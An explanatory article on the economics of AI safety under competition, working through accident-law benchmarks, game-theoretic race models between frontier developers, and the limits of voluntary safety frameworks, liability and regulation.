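# Why self-regulation under competition underprovides safety

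## What does the claim say?

Under self-regulation, a company or industry writes, monitors and enforces its own safety rules without being legally required to. Much of the safety work on frontier AI takes this form. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), largely decide for themselves which tests to run before a release and what to do if a model fails one. According to a common economic argument, self-regulating companies will underprovide safety while they compete with one another, meaning that they will spend less on it, or delay less for it, than people would choose if they counted all the costs and benefits to everyone.

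The argument does not depend on careless or dishonest managers. It has four steps:

1. Safety costs a company time or money.
2. Much of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays.
3. Outsiders cannot check how much safety the company has provided.
4. A promise of safety therefore earns little reward when a company keeps it and little punishment when a company breaks it, while rivals that do less may pull ahead.

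If buyers bore all the harm from a product and could see how safe it was, they would pay more for a safer one, and a company that wanted their money would supply it, but each of these steps can fail.

### The benchmark

Judging whether there is "too little" safety requires a standard of comparison. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the social goal to be minimising the sum of the cost of taking care and the expected losses from accidents. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm an accident would do (100 in Shavell's example), the best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. At that level, one more unit of care costs as much as the expected harm it prevents.

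| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2. High care is therefore wasteful, even though it leads to the fewest accidents. A person who does not have to compensate his victims will take no care, because care costs him something and saves him nothing. Care is then underprovided, and the total cost is 15 instead of 13.

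The benchmark also has to include the benefits of the risky activity. Shavell extends the example to an activity that people can repeat, where each round with moderate care costs 13 in care and expected losses. The first round is worth 40 to the person who does it, the second 20 and the third 9, so the best number of rounds is two, even though zero rounds would prevent every accident.

For an AI model, the equivalent of a forgone round is a delayed release. Holding a model back for six months of testing may prevent some harm, but users lose six months of whatever the model would have done for them, and that loss counts against the testing, as do the testers' wages. So not running every possible test doesn't by itself mean that a developer has provided too little safety. A critic has to argue that the next test, or another week of waiting, would have prevented enough harm to outweigh the losses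 to everyone concerned.

Nobody can fill in Shavell's table for a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 independent experts helped guide, states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. The claim therefore predicts that competing companies will fall short of the benchmark, but not by how much.

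### Why a company's sums differ from society's

Making a product safe requires spending on data collection, testing and research, and sometimes makes the product slower or more restricted. It also takes time, and a company that delays may lose a first-mover advantage, which is the extra profit or position gained by developing or releasing a product before rivals. For example, the first AI assistant that an office adopts may stay there because retraining the staff on another is a nuisance. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing with OpenAI affiliations, add in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that an early company can keep its innovations secret or patent them, and can get hold of scarce hardware, data and researchers first. Where such advantages are large, a company loses far more from a month's delay for extra testing than it spends on the testing itself.

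External harm is harm that a company causes to others and does not pay for. Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives the example of an $80 spark-catching device that would remove a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss to a neighbour. The expected loss is $100, so the device is worth buying, but an owner who would not have to compensate the neighbour saves $80 by going without. Askell and colleagues cite the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

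Some of the benefit of safety also goes to a developer's business customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a booking chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider gains from preventing the error only as far as it can negotiate a higher access fee, so it may invest too little in safety. In the model, however, competition among the agencies generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. This result covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, but it suggests that competition does not harm safety in every part of the market.

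Information asymmetry means that one party knows or can find out things that others cannot check. An airline passenger, for example, cannot inspect the flight software. AI developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies do not disclose much of this, and that they have some legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure.

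A buyer who cannot check a company's claims must rely on its word, so it matters whether that word is a credible commitment. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect a company to keep because breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. For example, a builder makes a credible commitment to finish on time if he forfeits a deposit for finishing late. A developer's pledge to delay a dangerous model is more like a builder's bare promise to hurry, unless somebody can detect a breach and penalize it.

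Only part of this reasoning depends on competition, since a company with no rivals would still skip the spark-catcher. Rivals make delay a disadvantage. They can also start a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because others do or might, leaving all less safe. Askell and colleagues describe such a race as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them kept to a safer pace, yet each expects to do better by speeding up. Formal race models set out the conditions under which even a developer that values safety cuts it. Askell and colleagues argue that companies have a stronger incentive to hold back when they trust one another to do the same and when they would lose little if that trust were misplaced.

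### Customers, liability and regulation

Many industries compete hard and still make fairly safe products. Askell and colleagues attribute this to three forces outside the company. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, or pay less for them. Liability law makes a company compensate people it harms. Regulation sets standards that a company must meet whatever its customers want.

Customers alone can put strong pressure on companies to make products safe. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for widely sold products such as drugs and cars, buyers and regulators already push so hard for safety that the threat of lawsuits may add little. It reports that product liability produced no measurable gain in safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. It considers the case for liability stronger when the people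 harmed are not customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, who cannot punish the oil company by shopping elsewhere. AI models can harm both customers and strangers. A user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is in roughly the position of a drug buyer, while the victim of a cyberattack that someone else carried out with a model is closer to the fishermen. The underprovision claim is much stronger for the cyberattack victim than for the chatbot user.

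Askell and colleagues give reasons to think all three forces are weaker in AI than elsewhere. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model, and waiting for failures to reveal it works poorly if some failures are irreversible. Developers may also misjudge the risk, and an overconfident company will underinvest even in protecting its own customers. Liability works badly when harm is diffuse, as with a general loss of trust in online sources, because victims can hardly attribute it to one company. It also works badly when the damage would exceed everything a company has, because the company cannot lose more than that and so may give the risk too little weight. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, may move too slowly, and face companies that can relocate.

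The same paper raises the possibility that a sudden jump in capability would leave one company years ahead. Customers and courts would then respond too late to matter, and the three authors suggest that measures taken in advance, including industry self-regulation, might do more good. They see self-regulation as one possible way out of the race, so their argument is not a general case against it. They cite the US nuclear power industry's inspection body as a relatively successful example.

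Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together made them bear more of the cost of safety failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the point and adds insurance systems and the preference of patients and doctors for proven medicines. If this is right, competition is dangerous only where these forces are weak.

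Governments have passed AI laws since 2019, when Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and South Korea has passed a law on high-impact systems. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess in detail how these laws would affect actual risks.

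Askell and colleagues attach two caveats. One is that moving first may bring little or no advantage in AI. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for clearer rules, and some scholars think late entrants often do better. The paper explicitly analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. Without such an advantage, speed is worth less and a race to the bottom is less likely, although external harm remains. The other caveat is that treating companies as if they cared only about profit is a simplification. Askell and colleagues find it implausible, since the people who run and staff AI companies often care about the effects of their work. The paper uses the simplification as a kind of worst case, and Askell and colleagues worry that repeating it could help to make it true.

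### What frontier developers do now

Self-regulation by frontier developers consists mainly of published policies and promises. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the commitments have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer adds security, access controls and monitoring. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a "High" capability level calls for safeguards, and a "Critical" level calls for a halt to further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

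Developers have also jointly made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the main example, and several signatories later published frameworks. Companies also usually choose who examines their models, sometimes their own staff and sometimes outside testers, who often have limited access. For its highest risk score, NVIDIA's framework calls for approval by an independent committee and gives NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee as the example. A third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to the evidence examines a company's safety claims, would be a stronger check. But Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

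Bengio and colleagues largely agree with the economists about incentives. They list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on third parties, such as the people whom users depict in non-consensual intimate images. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They add that it remains unclear whether existing liability law suits such cases. They often qualify their claims with "may", and they rely more on economic reasoning and examples than on measurements of how much developers underinvest in safety.

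Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues see only limited evidence on whether these work over the long term, and they cite a study of earlier pledges that found they were unevenly fulfilled. Most of the frameworks are recent, and there is little public information about compliance. Without better incident reporting and monitoring, outsiders cannot tell how much harm the voluntary measures prevent, so they cannot compare the measures with Shavell's benchmark.

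## Why would a developer that wants safety provide too little of it?

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when competition leads a developer to take more risk even though it wants to avoid accidents. In most of their models, taking care lowers a developer's chance of winning, and the developer weighs that loss against its own share of the harm from an accident.

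### Two developers and one prize

In a made-up example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to whichever finishes a new AI system first. Each can work carefully or fast. If they work at the same speed, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. The winner's system causes an accident with probability 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if it was fast. An accident costs society 1,000. The winner pays 40 of that, and the other 960 is external harm.

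If both developers are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning 98, which is 100 minus an expected accident loss of 2 (5% of 40), so each can expect 49. A developer that goes fast alone has an 80% chance of winning 92, because its expected accident loss is 8, so it can expect 73.6 and its careful rival 19.6. If both go fast, each can expect 46.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 49, B gets 49 | A gets 19.6, B gets 73.6 |
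| **A goes fast** | A gets 73.6, B gets 19.6 | A gets 46, B gets 46 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does. Its payoff rises from 49 to 73.6 if B is careful, and from 19.6 to 46 if B is fast. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had been careful. The public loses much more, because expected harm rises from 50 to 200. The example leaves out what users gain from getting the system sooner. By Shavell's standard, the faster pace would be justified only if the value of earlier release plus any savings on care exceeded the extra 150 of expected harm.

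The developers would race even for a much smaller speed advantage. With the other numbers unchanged, going fast remains each developer's best choice, whatever the other does, as long as a lone fast developer wins more than about 53% of the time. But some advantage is necessary, so the temptation to go fast would disappear if customers favoured the careful developer enough to make up for its delay.

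### What an accident costs the developers

The winner's own loss (*L* = 40) matters just as much. Against a careful rival, a developer expects 80 − 0.16*L* from going fast and 50 − 0.025*L* from being careful, so going fast is better for it if *L* is below about 222. Against a fast rival, it expects 50 − 0.1*L* from going fast and 20 − 0.01*L* from being careful, so going fast is better for it if *L* is below about 333.

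Below 222, then, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both were careful. Between 222 and 333, they are in a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching its rival. "All careful" and "all fast" are both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Above 333, each developer does best by being careful, whatever the other does. The race would therefore stop if the winner had to bear only a third of the cost to society, which is one reason economists take an interest in liability.

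So far we have assumed that the loser of the race loses nothing in an accident. But a developer that fears being harmed in a disaster, or cares about the victims, minds an accident whoever caused it. Suppose that an accident is as bad for each developer as losing *D*, whichever of them won, and that this loss replaces the winner's bill. The chance of an accident is 5% if both are careful, 17% if one goes fast, and 20% if both do. A developer that slows down while its rival races gives up 30 in expected prize money and lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, from 20% to 17%. It will slow down only if *D* is above 1,000.

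| Best choice for each developer | Only the winner loses (*L*) | Both lose, whoever won (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| Go fast, whatever the rival does | below about 222 | below 250 |
| Do what the rival does | about 222 to 333 | 250 to 1,000 |
| Be careful, whatever the rival does | above about 333 | above 1,000 |

Fear of a shared disaster thus makes a safe outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If *D* is 600, each developer gets 20 when both are careful and −70 when both are fast, so both would much rather be careful together. But a developer that is careful alone gets −82, so if each expects the other to be fast, both will be fast. Even a developer that weighed the full 1,000 of social harm as heavily as its own financial losses would gain nothing by being careful alone.

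### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Writers on AI often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does so for rival countries. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses for safety while its opponent continues always becomes less secure by this measure, so every country cuts safety work to the minimum it can. This conclusion depends on the formula leaving out the loss from a disaster that would hit both sides.

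Critics reply that racing is against a country's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases several risks, that its rewards may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The case for racing weakens if *W* is small, or if technological uncertainty means that a lead in capability does little to secure victory. But modellers disagree about whether the advantages of racing outweigh the risks. A RAND report on competition between countries weighs first-mover advantages against the risks and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

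Some developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These remarks fit the middle row of the table, where each developer prefers to stop if its rivals stop, but they are weak evidence because executives have reasons to sound responsible.

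The same three-way division appears in a richer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower fixed rate *g*. Once the leading system is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*. Which outcomes are stable depends on the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous it is to race from a point where capability and safety are level:

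- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either would gain by racing ahead.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

The width of the middle range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows with the damage a rival's progress does to a firm's profit. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival has caught up, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off if they both kept to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms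 only their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues also found a dilemma only in a middle range of risk. In their model, developers imitate whichever strategies earn the most, and unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and *s* is 1.5, developers end up behaving safely if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more by being safe, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives them the highest average payoff, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation in this range could do harm. But their measure of social welfare averages only the developers' payoffs, so it leaves out any harm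 that unsafe development could do to everyone else, as it does in the two-developer example.

The critics are therefore probably right that "prisoner's dilemma" is the wrong name for a race towards a catastrophe that the racers greatly fear. It better suits lesser harms, such as a fraud committed with a model that does the model's developer little harm. Developers can provide too little safety in both situations, but the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would break an agreement even if it were sure that its rival would keep it, so it needs a penalty, or a fear of retaliation if the two will meet again. In a stag hunt, convincing evidence that the rival has slowed down may be enough.

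### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The two-developer example allows only two levels of care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, let teams choose any level and worked out how far they would cut it. The model runs as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more to the result and skimping on safety matters less.
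2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

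Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team leads the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore leave the leader alone as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

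*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so accepts an 80% chance of disaster. It ranks disaster as the worst possible outcome, but it cuts safety because a more careful leader would lose to a rival willing to take even greater risks. With the same lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 if *e* falls to 0.5, and complete safety if *e* falls to 0.2.

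More teams usually mean more danger. When teams know each other's capabilities, the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the field grows. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the average disaster risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others, so extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough.

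Reducing enmity lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. For two teams with *μ* = 1, the average risk falls from 67% to 42% when *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. A company can have a high *e* without hating its rivals, simply because the winner will take the whole market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this feature of the model to study a promise by all developers to donate part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that the developers value as highly as their own profits, winning matters less and *e* is effectively halved. This works only if developers expect the winner to keep the promise.

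These very high risks follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, that the slightest lead decides the race, and that the teams choose only once. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the losers' safety doesn't affect the risk.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. One might expect openness to calm a race, but they found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

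| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, while a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay in front. In the second row, however, letting teams see each other's capabilities is safer than letting each see only its own, so secrecy is not always safer in the model.

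The result also depends on the rule that the slightest lead wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with a chance of winning that grows with the size of the lead. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In an early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), rivals that learn they are close in capability compete harder and cut safety, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. The first effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, that knowledge makes the race safer.

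The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and each side is tempted to free-ride on the other's safety efforts, which protect both.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game chose unsafe development more often if they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. This suggests that learning of a rival's lead can make people less careful even when their general attitude to risk has not changed, though a simplified race cannot show how much a company's board would risk.

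Knowing whether a rival has stopped may have quite different effects from knowing how capable it is, because a developer that can see a rival stop can stop in return. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that keep advancing their technology until they stop for good. If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop, but only if the other does. When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, they never go beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. Either firm can safely stop there because it knows that the other will see this and follow.

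That reassurance can fail if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, because there are then equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help. When each firm has only moderate trust in the other's rationality, faster detection can at first tempt both to wait for the other to stop, but still faster detection makes early stopping stable again. Fudenberg and Koh assume here that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so firms that stop can keep selling what they have built without further risk.

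Secret internal models create a similar problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain one however long the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, a safe pace is stable only if the delay is short enough. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to each other this way, because each team chooses its level of safety only once, before the race ends.

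### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

Chips and skilled researchers are scarce, so a firm that uses them to move faster cannot also use them to make its systems safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

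They find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which no team knows any capability, helps explain why. A team's own safety level matters only if it wins. With two equal teams, each wins half the time, but with ten, each wins a tenth of the time, so a team in a large field has less to lose by cutting its precautions. The amount that cutting them adds to its chance of winning does not shrink in the same way.

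The model also has a critical market size, above which firms cut safety so far that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

The two-developer example shows the same logic when *D* is 600. A developer that wins by going fast gets a prize of 100 but faces an expected loss of 120, so winning is worth −20. Dropping out while its rival races is worth −120, because the developer loses any chance of the prize and still faces the 20% risk of disaster. Racing is worth −70, so it is better than dropping out. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think this kind of reasoning helps explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI while investing billions in it. It also gives a firm a selfish reason to support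 regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to the university's account, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms.

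The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the industry's total resources stay the same when the number of firms changes. A real entrant may bring new money and chips, which would change the total as well as how firms divide it. The second is that a catastrophe hits every firm, including those that have left the race. If dropping out gave a firm some protection, it would have less reason to continue once winning was no longer worth the risk.

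*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing that other models combine. Each lab wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds for all of them. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%.

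The prize accounts for most of the difference in this scenario. Removing the contest for it before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but its share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal. That average drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest must be to produce such a race, but it provides no evidence that real labs are in one.

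Gan also finds that extra labs make each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

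The two papers differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that if a firm credibly commits to developing more slowly and safely, its competitors will slow down too, and all may be better off. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Gan adds that rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided, and that they might not slow down at all.

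## Does competition always lower safety?

In the two-developer example, and in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, competition can only lower safety because care slows a developer down and customers don't pay extra for it. In some models where a developer can learn from a rival's mistakes or lose business over its own, competition makes firms more careful. Studies of real industries have found that competition can either raise or lower safety.

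### One firm with no rival

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when a firm releases an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. They begin with a single firm, which shows how much of the problem would remain without any competition. The model has two periods, and the firm has two main options:

- It can release the system at once. Everybody then learns whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, it does harm in the first period and the firm withdraws it.
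- It can spend the first period testing in private and decide afterwards. The test never gives a false alarm, but it catches a real flaw only some of the time.

Suppose that a safe system earns the firm 100 per period, while an unsafe one causes 1,000 in harm, of which the firm pays 100. The test catches 80% of flaws. Releasing at once earns the firm an extra period's profit if the system is safe, but exposes it to flaws that the test would have caught. The paper's formulas imply that the firm releases at once if the chance of a flaw is below 56%.

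Whether that is too early depends on how much consumers gain. Choi and colleagues show that the firm's interests match society's only when

unpaid harm ÷ the firm's liability = consumers' gain ÷ the firm's profit.

In the example, the firm does not pay for 900 of the harm, which is nine times its liability. It therefore gets the timing right only if consumers gain 900 per period, nine times its profit. If they gain 200, testing first is better for society whenever the chance of a flaw is above 27%, so the firm releases too early when the chance is between 27% and 56%. If consumers gain more than 900, the firm is too cautious, because it ignores most of what they lose by waiting.

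Making the firm pay for all the harm would not fix this. The firm would bear the full 1,000 but collect only 100 of the 300 that a safe system is worth to everyone each period, so it would release at once only if the chance of a flaw were below 11%. A liability of 333 would give the right timing. Shavell's injurer should pay for the whole harm because he keeps the whole benefit of his activity, but an AI developer's users usually get some of the benefit.

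### Two firms that choose when to release

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms are selling, they split the market equally, unless one released earlier and proved safe, in which case it keeps more than half when its rival arrives. The two systems' risks may also be correlated. Developers build many AI systems with similar methods or on the same few underlying models, so a flaw in one system makes a flaw in the other more likely.

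The table gives each firm's expected profit in two examples, calculated from the paper's formulas. In both examples, the firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. A safe system again earns 100 per period for whoever supplies the market, and an unsafe one costs its suppliers 100. In the first example, the chance of a flaw is 55%, the test catches every flaw, and a firm that releases first keeps 90% of the market. In the second, the chance of a flaw is 60%, the test catches 75% of flaws, and the firm that releases first keeps 60%.

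| | Perfect test, large first-mover advantage | Weaker test, small first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms test first | 22.5 each | 6.9 each |
| Only one releases early | 30.5 for that firm, 4.5 for its rival | 4 for that firm, 16 for its rival |
| Both release early | 17.5 each | 10 each |

The first example is a race to the bottom. Two firms acting together would test, because an untested release loses 10 on average in the first period and reveals nothing that the test would not. But each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and their combined profit falls by 10. Society loses far more from the early release, 415 on average if the harm is 1,000 and consumers gain 200 per period.

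Better liability stops this race in some cases. If consumers gained 200, the single-firm rule would raise liability to 333, and both firms would then test. But if consumers gained 900, the rule would leave liability at its existing level of 100, and the firms would still race. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend measures that could reduce first-mover advantages, such as support for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Where that is not enough, they suggest release rules based on a risk assessment.

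Similar systems make a race more likely. If the risks in the first example were unrelated, a firm's rival might turn out to be unsafe and leave it the whole market, so the firm would gain less from moving first. Each firm would earn 34.9 if both tested, while a firm that released early alone would earn 33.0. If both released early, each would earn 29.9, while a firm that tested alone would earn 26.8. Each firm would therefore test if it expected its rival to test, and release early if it expected its rival to release early. This game is a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues call its bad outcome, in which both firms release early, a race driven by "fear of missing out". They find that counting such cases greatly widens the conditions under which a race can occur.

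In the second example, competition makes the firms wait longer to release. Each firm wants the other to release first, because their systems are nearly identical and the rival's experience in the market would show whether its own system is safe. Waiting is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both wait, although both would earn more if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry".

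The name could mislead, because the paper measures these distortions against the firms' joint profit. With a harm of 1,000 and a consumer gain of 200, early release by both firms in the second example would add an average of 120 in benefits but 337.5 in harm. The firms' reluctance to release first therefore hurts them but helps everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that when the possible harm is large and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, competition that makes firms wait for each other can bring them closer to Shavell's benchmark.

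For the general case, Choi and colleagues set the firm's liability equal to one period's profit and look at systems that are more likely than not to be unsafe. They assume that firms settle on the outcome that is better for both when more than one is stable:

- When the chance of a flaw is not far above 50%, competition can cause a race to the bottom.
- When the chance is higher, competition can make firms wait for each other.
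- When the chance is above about 73%, no firm releases early, whether the firms compete or cooperate, so competition makes no difference.

Whether firms race or wait too long depends partly on the first-mover advantage. At a 60% chance of a flaw, a race can occur if the first firm would keep more than 75% of the market, while below that share the firms may wait too long. Either distortion occurs only for some combinations of test quality and similarity between the systems.

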